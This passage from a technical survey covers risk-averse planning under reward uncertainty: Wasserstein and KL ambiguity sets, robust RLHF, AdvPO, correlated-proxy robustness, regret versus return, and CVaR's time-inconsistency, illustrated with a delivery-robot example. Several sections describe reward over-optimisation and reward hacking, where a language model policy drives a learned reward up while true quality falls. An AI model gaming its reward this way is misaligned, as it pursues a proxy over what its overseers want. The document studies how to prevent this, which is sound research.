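With the Wasserstein distance, the adversary can move probability to reward functions that do not appear in any sample. Each move is measured by the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two reward functions, and the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other.

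Suppose the distance between two reward functions in the yard is the difference in their penalties for each step on the unfamiliar surface. With a radius of δ, the adversary can raise the average penalty by δ. This lowers the shortcut's expected return by 10δ and the careful shortcut's by 3δ, and leaves the detour's unchanged. The table compares the sets for the full posterior and for a posterior that lacks the tenth reward function.

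| Route | Full posterior: bounded (α = 0.8) or KL (ε = 0.51) | Full posterior: Wasserstein (δ = 0.6) | Tenth missing: bounded or KL, any size | Tenth missing: Wasserstein (δ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −15 | −1 | 10 | 4 |
| Careful shortcut | −1.5 | 2.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the tenth reward function is missing, the robot goes straight across the surface under the reweighting sets, at any level of caution. It takes the careful shortcut under the Wasserstein set, even though none of the sampled reward functions penalises the surface.

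This protection depends on the distance, because someone had to decide that the adversary could change the penalty for the surface, and by how much relative to other rewards. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a related limitation for language models, which is that the distance may not reflect what people consider similar.

If nothing else restricts the rewards, the Wasserstein set also ignores the spread of the posterior, which the other two sets use. Wang and colleagues show that the mean reward functions it allows are then exactly those within δ of the posterior's mean, so all the caution comes from δ. With δ = 0.6, for example, a robot that was certain of a penalty of 0.5 per step would score the three routes at −1, 2.7 and 4. A robot with the full posterior gives them the same scores, although nine of that posterior's candidates have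 no penalty and one has a penalty of 5. If rewards must stay within fixed limits, changing the radius δ can produce any level of caution from none to the maximum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the sample average and a large enough one gives ordinary worst-case planning.

### Three meanings of "robust RLHF"

Researchers who train language models use DRO against at least three kinds of uncertainty, often under similar names.

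In the first kind, the reward is uncertain, and the adversary picks an unfavourable reward function that is still compatible with the evidence, as in the rest of this section. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty to the training objective and shows that, for rewards linear in known features, this is equivalent to planning for the worst reward weights in a confidence set around the fitted ones.

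The second kind places the ambiguity set around the distribution of recorded preference comparisons, because future users may differ from the people who supplied them. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) develops training updates for Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared sets, and tests them on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. A set that only reweights the comparisons gives little protection against a bias that all the annotators share, since the bias remains under any reweighting.

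Finally, *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) addresses changes in prompts, such as new wording, formats and languages. The method trains the model against an adversary that gives more weight to the segments of a response where the training loss is high. This raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 4.4 percentage points. It takes the reward signal as given, so a model trained this way could pursue a mistaken reward more reliably.

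### Adversarial policy optimisation

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvPO, an early method for the first kind of uncertainty. It addresses over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses falls. Ensembles can detect this but require several large reward models in memory, whereas AdvPO needs only one.

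A reward model's last layer computes the reward as w · e, where e is a vector of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and w is a vector of weights. Zhang and colleagues trust the features, which draw on the language model's broad training, but not the weights, which come only from the preference data. They build a matrix M by adding up eeᵀ over the responses in that data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new response's reward is then

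b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b sets the size of the confidence region. This is small for responses like those in the data and large for unfamiliar ones.

The adversary can choose any weights in the confidence region around the fitted weights ŵ. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy's worst advantage over the references is

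ŵ · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO maximises this expression minus the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. The expression has the same form as Delage and Mannor's percentile formula for a normal posterior, with M⁻¹ as the covariance matrix and b in place of z. The references are meant to prevent excessive pessimism. A policy that matches their average features has g = 0, so it incurs no penalty for uncertainty.

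In a first test, a 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and the policy and its learned reward model had 7 billion parameters each. Under PPO, the learned reward rose while the true reward eventually fell. The policy trained with AdvPO stayed closer to the initial model and kept a high true reward. The uncertainty estimate also tracked the gap between the two rewards better than an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did, particularly on summaries.

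Zhang and colleagues then trained on real human preferences and compared responses in pairs, using GPT-4 and human labelling. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won, tied and lost on Anthropic HH, a dataset of assistant conversations, and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries.

| AdvPO compared with | Anthropic HH: win / tie / lose | TL;DR: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
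| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

On TL;DR, much of the improvement seems to come from the references. AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO had the references too. Without the references, AdvPO lost to the full method by 57 points, the same margin as PPO, which suggests that the adversary alone added little. On Anthropic HH, where the references were of mixed quality, the lead over PPO was about the same with or without the references (10 and 11 points), so the adversary accounts for more of the improvement there.

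The confidence region covers only errors in the last layer. If the features don't distinguish a good response from one that merely looks good, no choice of weights can separate them, so the true reward lies outside the set.

### All rewards correlated with a proxy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the weaker assumption that the true reward has a correlation c with a known proxy, over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. The adversary can choose any reward function with that correlation.

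First they rescale the proxy and the candidate rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every allowed reward is then c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The adversary controls only the remainder, which it makes low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst average reward per step is

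cJ − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − J²)

Here J is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. A policy with J = 2 and χ² = 5 scores 1.36 if c = 0.9 but −0.12 if c = 0.4. The reference policy always scores 0, so the agent should keep the reference policy when the proxy is weaker (c = 0.4).

An earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), penalises √χ², so it penalises any departure from the reference. Subtracting J² removes the part of the departure that follows the proxy, where the adversary cannot vary the reward.

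If the new policy does something the reference policy never does, the adversary can assign that behaviour an arbitrarily low reward. A delivery robot whose reference policy is to take the detour would therefore score both shortcuts at minus infinity, however good the proxy is.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and on a language model. For the language model, the proxy reward came from a 70-million-parameter reward model and the true reward from an 8-billion-parameter one. The method achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the method maximises them. In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The method had a higher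 average return and a lower variance than ORPO over a wide range of correlations. Some of this advantage came from better estimation, because ORPO also improved when they trained its estimate of the occupancy ratio for longer.

### Over-conservatism and smaller sets

The usual objection to DRO is that a large set contains implausible rewards, and guarding against them lowers performance unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward and scored it with a separate, larger reward model. Standard DRO with a Wasserstein set improved that score by 0.79 at its peak, compared with 1.20 for PPO, which made no allowance for errors in the reward.

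Their analysis suggests why. When the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to individual rewards, the worst case subtracts δ times the largest probability that the policy gives to any single response. This penalty does not depend on which responses score well. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Once δ exceeds 1, the best policy splits its probability equally between the top two, and once δ exceeds 5, it gives a third to each, including the worst. Spreading probability equally protects against errors in individual rewards, but it discards a ranking that may be correct.

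The usual way to make the criterion less cautious is to shrink the set. Ang and colleagues note that intersecting several envelopes produces a less cautious score, so each additional fact about the reward can rule out some of the adversary's options. Liu and colleagues restrict the adversary to non-negative weights on known features, such as commuting time and acceleration in the traffic task. This version did best when the adversary had to use the same features.

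A smaller set helps only if it still contains the true reward. In the pandemic task, the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the policies with features from the true reward, some of them unseen in training, the policy optimised against the smaller set lost performance, while the one optimised against the larger set barely changed. Wang and colleagues kept the set but changed the adversary's target from the policy's return to its regret, which gave better results than PPO.

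## What performance is measured against: zero points, scale and regret

Regret and return can favour different policies because a cautious rule compares levels of return across reward functions. When the delivery robot looks for its worst cases, it ranks a return of −40 under the tenth reward function below a return of 10 under the other nine. That ranking depends on where each reward function's zero point lies, which doesn't affect a risk-neutral robot's choice of policy.

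Suppose the tenth reward function gives 80 for a delivery instead of 20. All three routes end in a delivery, so each return under that function rises by 60 and the differences between the routes stay the same.

| Route | Return under the other nine | Under the tenth: before, after | Mean: before, after | CVaR at α = 0.9: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −40, 20 | 5, 11 | −40, 10 |
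| Careful shortcut | 6 | −9, 51 | 4.5, 10.5 | −9, 6 |
| Detour | 4 | 4, 64 | 4, 10 | 4, 4 |

The shortcut still has the highest mean, by the same margin. But CVaR now favours the shortcut instead of the detour, although the tenth reward function penalises the surface as heavily as before. Every route now has its highest return under that function, so it falls outside the worst tenth of the posterior and the damage no longer affects CVaR. Maximin and the soft-min at τ = 20 also switch from the detour to the shortcut. An increase between 13 and 46 makes CVaR favour the careful shortcut, so CVaR can select any of the three routes, depending on the constant added.

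Adding a constant cᵢ to every policy's return under the i-th reward function shifts every policy's mean by Σ pᵢcᵢ, so the ranking by mean stays the same. The ranking by CVaR can change, because translation invariance, one of the four properties of coherent measures, covers only a constant that is the same under every reward function.

### Constants and units that the evidence leaves open

This matters because the evidence usually doesn't fix the constants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the preference predicted by the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the prediction. Demonstrations don't fix the constants either, because adding a constant to the Q* of every action multiplies the top and bottom of the Bayesian IRL likelihood by the same factor, which cancels.

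For a language model, the constant can even differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and the median across an ensemble are meaningless if its members have different constants. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 3 and response B at 1, while another scores them at 0 and 1. B has the higher minimum. If we add 5 to both of the second model's scores, A has the higher minimum, although neither model's preference has changed.

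To correct this, they add a small term to the training objective that pushes the two rewards in each compared pair to sum to zero. This places the zero for each prompt near the average reward of the responses people compared. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as judgements of factual accuracy, don't need the correction because those labels set the reward's absolute level.

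The unit of each reward function is also partly arbitrary, and here a risk-neutral agent has the same problem. Doubling the tenth reward function was enough to move the risk-neutral robot from the shortcut to the detour. Dividing it by ten moves a robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.8 the other way, because the three routes then score 3, 2.55 and 2.2. (At α = 0.9 the detour wins for any positive multiple, since the tail contains only the tenth function.)

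Researchers usually choose the unit of reward by convention. Brown and colleagues scaled each sampled vector of feature weights to length 1. Wang and colleagues subtracted the running mean from each reward model's scores in an ensemble, then divided by the running standard deviation. Subtracting the mean also sets the zero point.

A convention like this can affect how much harm the agent can represent. Suppose the robot's designer scales every reward function to a length of 20. A function with weights of 20 for a delivery, −1 for a step and −2,000 for a step on the surface then has weights of about 0.2, −0.01 and −20. Under the scaled function, the shortcut's return is about −200 instead of about −20,000. The function still ranks the routes in the same order, but it counts only a hundredth as much against the shortcut in the average over the posterior.

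### Reference points in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the problem of setting a zero point when they chose a planner for Lavaland. Adding the same vector to every trajectory's features does not affect their inference, because the normalising constant cancels the shift, but it can change which trajectory the worst-case planner picks.

They show this with a choice between two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, its reward is zero under every sampled weight vector. The planner then takes the first action only if its reward is positive under every sample. Suppose the first action's reward is 9 under one sample and −1 under another. Its worst result is −1, so the planner takes the second action. If the designer instead sets the first action's features to zero, the second action's worst result is −9, and the planner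 takes the first. Whenever the samples disagree about which action is better, the planner's choice depends on where the designer arbitrarily placed the zeros.

The rewards therefore need a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The initial state. Its features become zero, so a robot that is very unsure of the rewards tends to stay where it is.
- The training feature counts, φ̃, which the robot would collect by following the proxy in training. A trajectory with the same totals scores zero under every sample, so an unsure robot tries to reproduce its training behaviour.
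- The other available trajectories. The planner subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ from each return under wᵢ, which leaves the log probability of the trajectory for a demonstrator with those weights. This favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

The third subtracts a smoothed version of the highest available return, so it comes close to measuring regret.

In a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland, the training feature counts worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, and expect the best reference to depend on the situation. The test maps kept the training map's ratio of dirt to grass, and although lava was new, the robot could usually still find a path much like those available in training. On a map where the target was much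 further away, no path could match the training feature counts.

### Measuring against a demonstrator

Comparing a policy with a reference policy under the same reward function always removes the constant:

[ρ(π, rᵢ) + cᵢ] − [ρ(π_ref, rᵢ) + cᵢ] = ρ(π, rᵢ) − ρ(π_ref, rᵢ)

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference for worst-case planning. They keep every reward function that explains a fixed set of comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. They need the reference because comparisons constrain the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not the reward of either one alone. They recommend using the distribution of the trajectories that people compared. The choice of reference also affects their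 performance guarantee, which depends on how well the data cover the difference between the reference and the policy the agent wants to match. The reference responses in AdvPO cancel the constant in the same way.

BROIL has a version of this kind, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. It replaces the return with

ψ(π, R) = ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Despite the name, higher values are better. With only a few demonstrations, the agent can't estimate how often the demonstrator visits every state, so it uses the average discounted feature totals of the demonstrations, μ̂_E. Its margin under the i-th sample is then rᵢ · u − wᵢ · μ̂_E, and the optimisation remains a linear program. In the expected-return part of the objective, the demonstrator's return is the same whatever the agent does and drops out. The reference therefore affects only the CVaR part,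 and at λ = 1 the two versions of BROIL give the same policy.

In the yard, the margins no longer depend on whether the tenth reward function gives 20 or 80 for a delivery, but they depend heavily on the reference. The table gives the CVaR of each route's margin at α = 0.9.

| Reference | Shortcut | Careful shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Careful shortcut | −31 | 0 | −2 |
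| Detour | −44 | −13 | 0 |

The robot takes whichever route the demonstrator took. That reference route has a margin of zero under every reward function, and another route can be chosen only if its margin is positive on average over its own worst tenth of the posterior. This is the two-action argument with the demonstrator's route in place of the row of zeros. The demonstrator's route is a better reference than a row of zeros because she usually has reasons for taking it, but it still makes a very cautious agent reluctant to take any other route.

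### A demonstration that leaves the red cells unexplained

Brown and colleagues compared the two versions of BROIL on a small grid of white and red cells, with an exit in the bottom right corner and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and left by the exit. This suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The demonstration never visited the top right, where the quickest way out crossed red cells. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used α = 0.95.

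At λ = 0, the return-based version took a shortcut across a red cell, while the version based on baseline regret avoided all red cells. As λ rose, the baseline-regret version became more likely to take the shortcut.

A simplified case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the demonstration crossed six white cells, and the agent can leave either by crossing eight white cells or by crossing three white and two red. One sampled reward function makes all cells costly, at −0.6 for white and −0.8 for red. Another makes only red costly, at −0.1 and −0.995. Ignoring discounting, the results are:

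| Path | Return, all cells costly | Return, only red costly | Margin, all cells costly | Margin, only red costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight white | −4.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Three white, two red | −3.4 | −2.29 | 0.2 | −1.69 |

When the agent judges paths by return, the worst case for both paths is the reward function that penalizes every cell, so it takes the shortcut through the red cells. The demonstrator would also have done badly under that function, so subtracting her return removes most of the loss. The worst case for the shortcut is then the function that penalizes only red cells, and the agent takes the longer path around them.

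The experiment also included two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy IRL is risk-neutral and is designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping behaviour as random as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning) plans for the reward function that is least favourable relative to the demonstrator, regardless of how well that function explains the demonstration. Its policy avoided red cells but often took a long time to leave.

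Both versions of BROIL had clearly better distributions of return over the posterior than these two methods, and the baseline-regret version also beat both in expected margin and CVaR. The comparison put LPAL at a disadvantage. LPAL originally assumed that the agent knows which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption, and their adapted version minimises the largest gap, in either direction, between the agent's feature totals and the demonstrator's. Crossing fewer white cells than the demonstrator on the way to the exit therefore counts as a gap, which gives the agent an incentive to take unnecessary steps and means it can at best match the demonstrator.

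The grid experiment doesn't show whether return or baseline regret is the better measure. Each version did best on the measure it optimised, and there was no true reward function to judge them by. Avoiding red is right if the demonstrator stayed off it because it was harmful, but wasteful if she had no need to cross it.

### Regret against the best policy

A reference policy isn't necessary. In the more common meaning of the word, the regret of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy for the same reward function:

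regret(π, r) = max over π′ of ρ(π′, r) − ρ(π, r)

The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested this criterion but didn't endorse it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to uncertain rewards. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines it for a finite list of MDPs that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

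The main argument for regret over maximin is that regret penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that same function. Adding a reward function under which every route returns −50 made a maximin robot indifferent, but a minimax-regret robot ignores the addition because every route has zero regret under it. Minimax regret also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any zero point. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 6, no other policy could have beaten it by more than 6 under any candidate reward function.

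In the yard, the best return is 10 under nine reward functions and 4 under the tenth. The corresponding regrets are 0 and 44 for the shortcut, 4 and 13 for the careful shortcut, and 6 and 0 for the detour. If the robot must commit to one route, minimax regret selects the detour, as maximin did. At less extreme levels of caution, regret and return can lead to different choices. A robot that minimises its average regret over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior takes the careful shortcut for α between 0.125 and 0.55, whereas CVaR of the return selected it only up to 0.25. The detour looks free of risk when measured by return, because it gives 4 under every reward function, but it has a regret of 6 under nine of them.

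With N sampled reward functions, minimising the largest regret is manageable. The agent solves one planning problem per sample to find the best return, then solves a linear program to choose the policy. Regan and Boutilier studied a harder case, in which the reward could be any function that satisfied a set of linear constraints. Their algorithm finds the best policy against a short list of pairs, each with a reward function and a rival policy. It then searches for the pair that causes the most regret, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The algorithm needed few rounds, but each search was a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which can be slow.

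### Worst-case regret for language models

When the adversary in Wasserstein DRO targets regret, as Wang and colleagues proposed, the problem for a single prompt has an exact solution. Let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of response i, πᵢ the probability that the policy gives it, and δ the total amount by which the adversary can change the rewards. To make the policy regret neglecting response i, the adversary raises that response's reward by δ. The policy collects a share πᵢ of the increase, so its regret grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). Taking the worst i gives

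worst regret = δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ

The dangerous responses are those with a high learned reward and a low probability.

The best policy follows a rule that Wang and colleagues compare to filling a vessel with water. It sets a threshold t, gives each response below the top one a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its reward exceeds t and zero otherwise, and gives the rest to the top response. A larger δ lowers the threshold and brings in more responses. For the earlier example of three responses with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the table compares this policy with that of ordinary DRO:

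| δ | Minimising worst regret | Maximising worst return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

At δ = 2, a policy that always gives the top response has a worst-case regret of 1, because the adversary can raise the second reward from 2 to 4. Giving the top response with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25 lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75, whichever reward the adversary raises. An even split has a worst-case regret of 1.5.

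The regret policy hedges without discarding the learned ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the learned ones, the regret policy's average true reward is at least as high as that of ordinary DRO. This is weaker support for regret than it may seem. With a correct ranking, the best policy is always to give the top response, so any hedging lowers the average true reward. The theorem shows only that the regret policy loses no more reward this way than ordinary DRO does.

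A language model can't list all possible responses, so the training algorithm works with samples. It builds on GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The algorithm adds a bonus to the learned reward of responses that a smoothed version of the adversary would be likely to pick. In the main version, the budget δ grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A simpler version gives the whole bonus to the most threatening response sampled for each prompt.

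The table shows how much each method improved the score given by the gold reward model, a separate evaluator, at the method's best point in training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
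| Worst-case return (ordinary DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The simpler version best isolates the effect of changing the target from return to regret. This change recovered nearly all the performance that ordinary DRO had lost, but the method still did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, which treat the learned reward as correct. The method beat GRPO only with the smoothed bonus and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for that version and used the gold reward model to choose between them, so part of its lead may come from tuning.

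The benefit also depends on the quality of the learned reward. In the main experiment, the learned and gold reward models agreed on 85.7 per cent of pairs of responses. With a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent, the methods performed similarly because there was little error to guard against. With a weaker one that agreed on 73.6 per cent, errors in the learned reward distorted training more, and the methods differed more in performance.

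### When the level of return matters

CVaR comes from finance, where returns share a zero and a unit because they are sums of money. An investor also has reason to worry most about the outcomes in which she is poorest, since a dollar matters more to her there. Neither point necessarily holds for a reward posterior. The tenth reward function is a different account of what the robot's owner wants, not a description of a world in which she is poorer, and whether it gives 20 or 80 for a delivery may be only a convention. The case for subtracting a reference is therefore strong when the rewards come from comparisons or demonstrations alone.

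The case for subtracting a reference is weaker when the absolute level of return is meaningful. If a designer has calibrated every candidate reward function against money or injuries, a return of −40 is equally bad under all of them, and subtracting a reference discards that information. A hospital that wants assurance that a robot won't injure patients needs a bound on the harm itself, because a robot that does no worse than its predecessor could still injure patients if the predecessor did.

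Measuring regret against the best policy avoids dependence on a poor demonstrator, but it makes the robot's choice depend on which other policies are available. Suppose someone opens a gate to a two-step route through a greenhouse, which returns 18 under nine reward functions and −100 under the tenth. The largest regrets become 44 for the shortcut, 13 for the careful shortcut, 14 for the detour and 104 for the greenhouse. The minimax-regret robot switches from the detour to the careful shortcut because of a route it would never take. A robot maximising the CVaR of the return would still choose the detour.

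Regret still depends on the scale of each reward function. If we multiply the tenth reward function by 0.4, the largest regret of the careful shortcut falls to 5.2, and it replaces the detour, whose largest regret is still 6, as the chosen route. A designer could divide each candidate's regrets by the gap between its best and worst routes, which cancels both the constant and the unit. In the original yard, the largest regrets would then be 1 for the shortcut, 0.67 for the careful shortcut and 1 for the detour. But this gives a reward function that is almost indifferent between the routes as much influence as one that treats the surface as catastrophic. It also makes the result depend more on which routes are available, since adding a route that is terrible under one reward function would shrink every other route's regret under that function.

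## Where the caution is applied: each step, each trajectory or the whole policy

Whether a cautious agent measures return or regret, it still has to decide how often to look for the worst case. It can pick the least favourable reward function afresh at every step, once for each trajectory, or once for the policy as a whole. With N sampled reward functions and no discounting, the three scores are:

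- per step: E[ Σₜ minᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]
- per trajectory: E[ minᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]
- per policy: minᵢ E[ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the agent's own choices. For any policy, the per-step score is at most the per-trajectory score, which is at most the per-policy score.

### Two parcels and two doors

Suppose the delivery robot carries two identical parcels past two doors. One household ordered a parcel, but the robot doesn't know which. Under the first reward function, leaving a parcel at the first door earns 10 and leaving one at the second earns −4. The second reward function reverses these values. The robot can stay at the depot, visit both doors, or toss a coin and visit only one.

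| Policy | Return under either reward function | Per-step minimum | Per-trajectory minimum | Per-policy minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One door, chosen by coin | 3 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Both doors | 6 | −8 | 6 | 6 |

The per-step robot stays at the depot, although visiting both doors is better under both reward functions. Its score of −8 would be correct only if neither household had ordered anything, which the posterior rules out. If there is time for only one door, the per-trajectory robot also stays at the depot, while the per-policy robot tosses the coin. In the original yard, all three scores are the same for each route because the tenth reward function never gives a higher reward than the others at any step.

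The per-step rule is much easier to use because the lowest reward for each state and action forms a single Markovian reward function, which an ordinary planner can maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the trajectory-wide version does not correspond to an MDP, and they suggest solving it with linear programming.

In their preliminary tests in Lavaland, the per-step minimum performed better, and the choice between the two versions made a larger difference than any other choice they varied. They suspect that the per-step version did better because the set of posterior samples was small. The per-step rule needs each terrain's worst case to appear in at least one sample, whereas the trajectory-wide rule needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain.

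Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains, and a fifth of the posterior penalises each one, independently of the others. With 10 samples, the chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample is 71 per cent, but the chance that at least one sample penalises all three is only 8 per cent. Missing that combination may not be a mistake, because only 0.8 per cent of reward functions under this posterior penalise all three. The per-step rule is also more cautious for any given set of samples, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from better use of the samples. The main experiment counted only entries into lava, which wouldn't show the reward lost by rejecting plans like visiting both doors.

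### One response or the whole policy

Ensemble rules for language models usually combine the reward models' scores for each response, then train on the result. BROIL first averages over everything the policy does under each reward function, and only then looks at the tail. The two approaches can disagree even with two reward models and two equally common prompts:

| Response | First reward model | Second reward model | Minimum |
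|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, bold | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, bold | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A language model trained on the per-response minimum gives the plain response to both prompts and averages 3 under either reward model. The bold responses score higher on the per-policy minimum because they average 4 under either model.

If one of the two reward models is correct everywhere, the bold policy is better on average whichever one it is. But if each reward model makes mistakes in different places, both zeros could be right, and the bold policy would earn no reward. Reward models that differ only in their random initialisation are probably closer to the second case, which favours the per-response rule. The per-policy rule also lets a good answer to one user make up for a bad answer to another, which may be unacceptable if the bad answer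 does serious harm.

### Abandoning a plan midway

In the earlier urgent-parcel example, routes F and G differed only under the last two of ten reward functions, where F returned 12 and 0 and G returned 5 both times. At α = 0.8, F had the higher CVaR, 6 against 5. Now suppose that the routes split at a fork, and that before the robot reaches it, the owner tells the robot whether the true reward function is among the first eight.

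If it is, the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the ninth and tenth functions are equally likely, and the worst fifth of this new posterior consists entirely of the tenth. F now has a CVaR of 0 and G still has 5, so the robot switches to G, even though its original plan already allowed for this message. By the standard the robot used at the depot, its actual behaviour scores 5 instead of 6. A rule is time-consistent if it never leads to such reversals, so CVaR is not time-consistent. This is another consequence of violating independence.

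A robot can also abandon a plan without receiving any evidence. Suppose a maximin robot has delivered the first of its two parcels and doesn't know whether that was the right door. If it replans from there and ignores the first delivery, the second door has a worst case of −4, so the robot goes home. Its overall worst case is then −4, which is worse than if it had visited both doors or never left. To avoid this, the robot must keep track of its total reward so far under each candidate reward function.

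One remedy is the static approach, which computes the CVaR of the total return once, at the start, and commits to that plan. The alternative is a nested rule, which applies CVaR at every stage to the scores of the next stage. A robot using the nested rule foresees that it will choose G after bad news, so it plans for G from the start. This is consistent, but it gives up F's better CVaR. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, add that a nested score may not measure the lower tail of the total return at all, and that nested rules often lead to overly conservative behaviour. At α = 0.8, a nested rule can multiply a probability by up to 5 at each stage, or by almost ten million over ten stages.

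Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a nested rule for an agent with a posterior over environments. The rule treats the unknown parameters as if they were redrawn independently at each step. If only the reward is unknown, this means replacing each reward with its own CVaR, so the robot with two parcels would again stay at the depot. They prove that the rule's pessimism shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. That theorem assumes known rewards and unknown transitions, so it doesn't apply to a reward posterior that stays wide.

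### Why static CVaR resists backward planning

Planners usually work backwards from the end of a task, choosing the best action at each state. To do this for static CVaR, many published algorithms add the current risk level to the state. In the adversary's version of CVaR, this level records how much of its allowance for changing probabilities the adversary has left. The method correctly computes the CVaR of a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can fail when used to choose a policy.

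In their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two equally likely states. One state gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double any probability. Refusing the gamble gives the best possible CVaR, 0, while accepting it gives −14. The algorithm computes a CVaR of 4, which no policy achieves.

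The error comes from letting the agent respond to the adversary. If the adversary uses its whole allowance to make the state with the gamble certain, it can't also make the loss more likely, so the algorithm accepts the gamble, which is worth 40 on average. If the adversary leaves the two states equally likely, it can still double the probability of losing 50, so the algorithm takes the 0. A real agent can't see how the adversary has split its allowance and must choose one action for all cases. Using a finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar method works for VaR, while the published method for entropic value at risk (the worst expected return in a KL ball) fails even for a fixed policy.

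*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that when a policy depends on the risk level, this calculation can overstate its CVaR but never understate it. The paper also describes an environment where starting levels of α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 require three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level, so no single policy of this kind can be best for every starting level.

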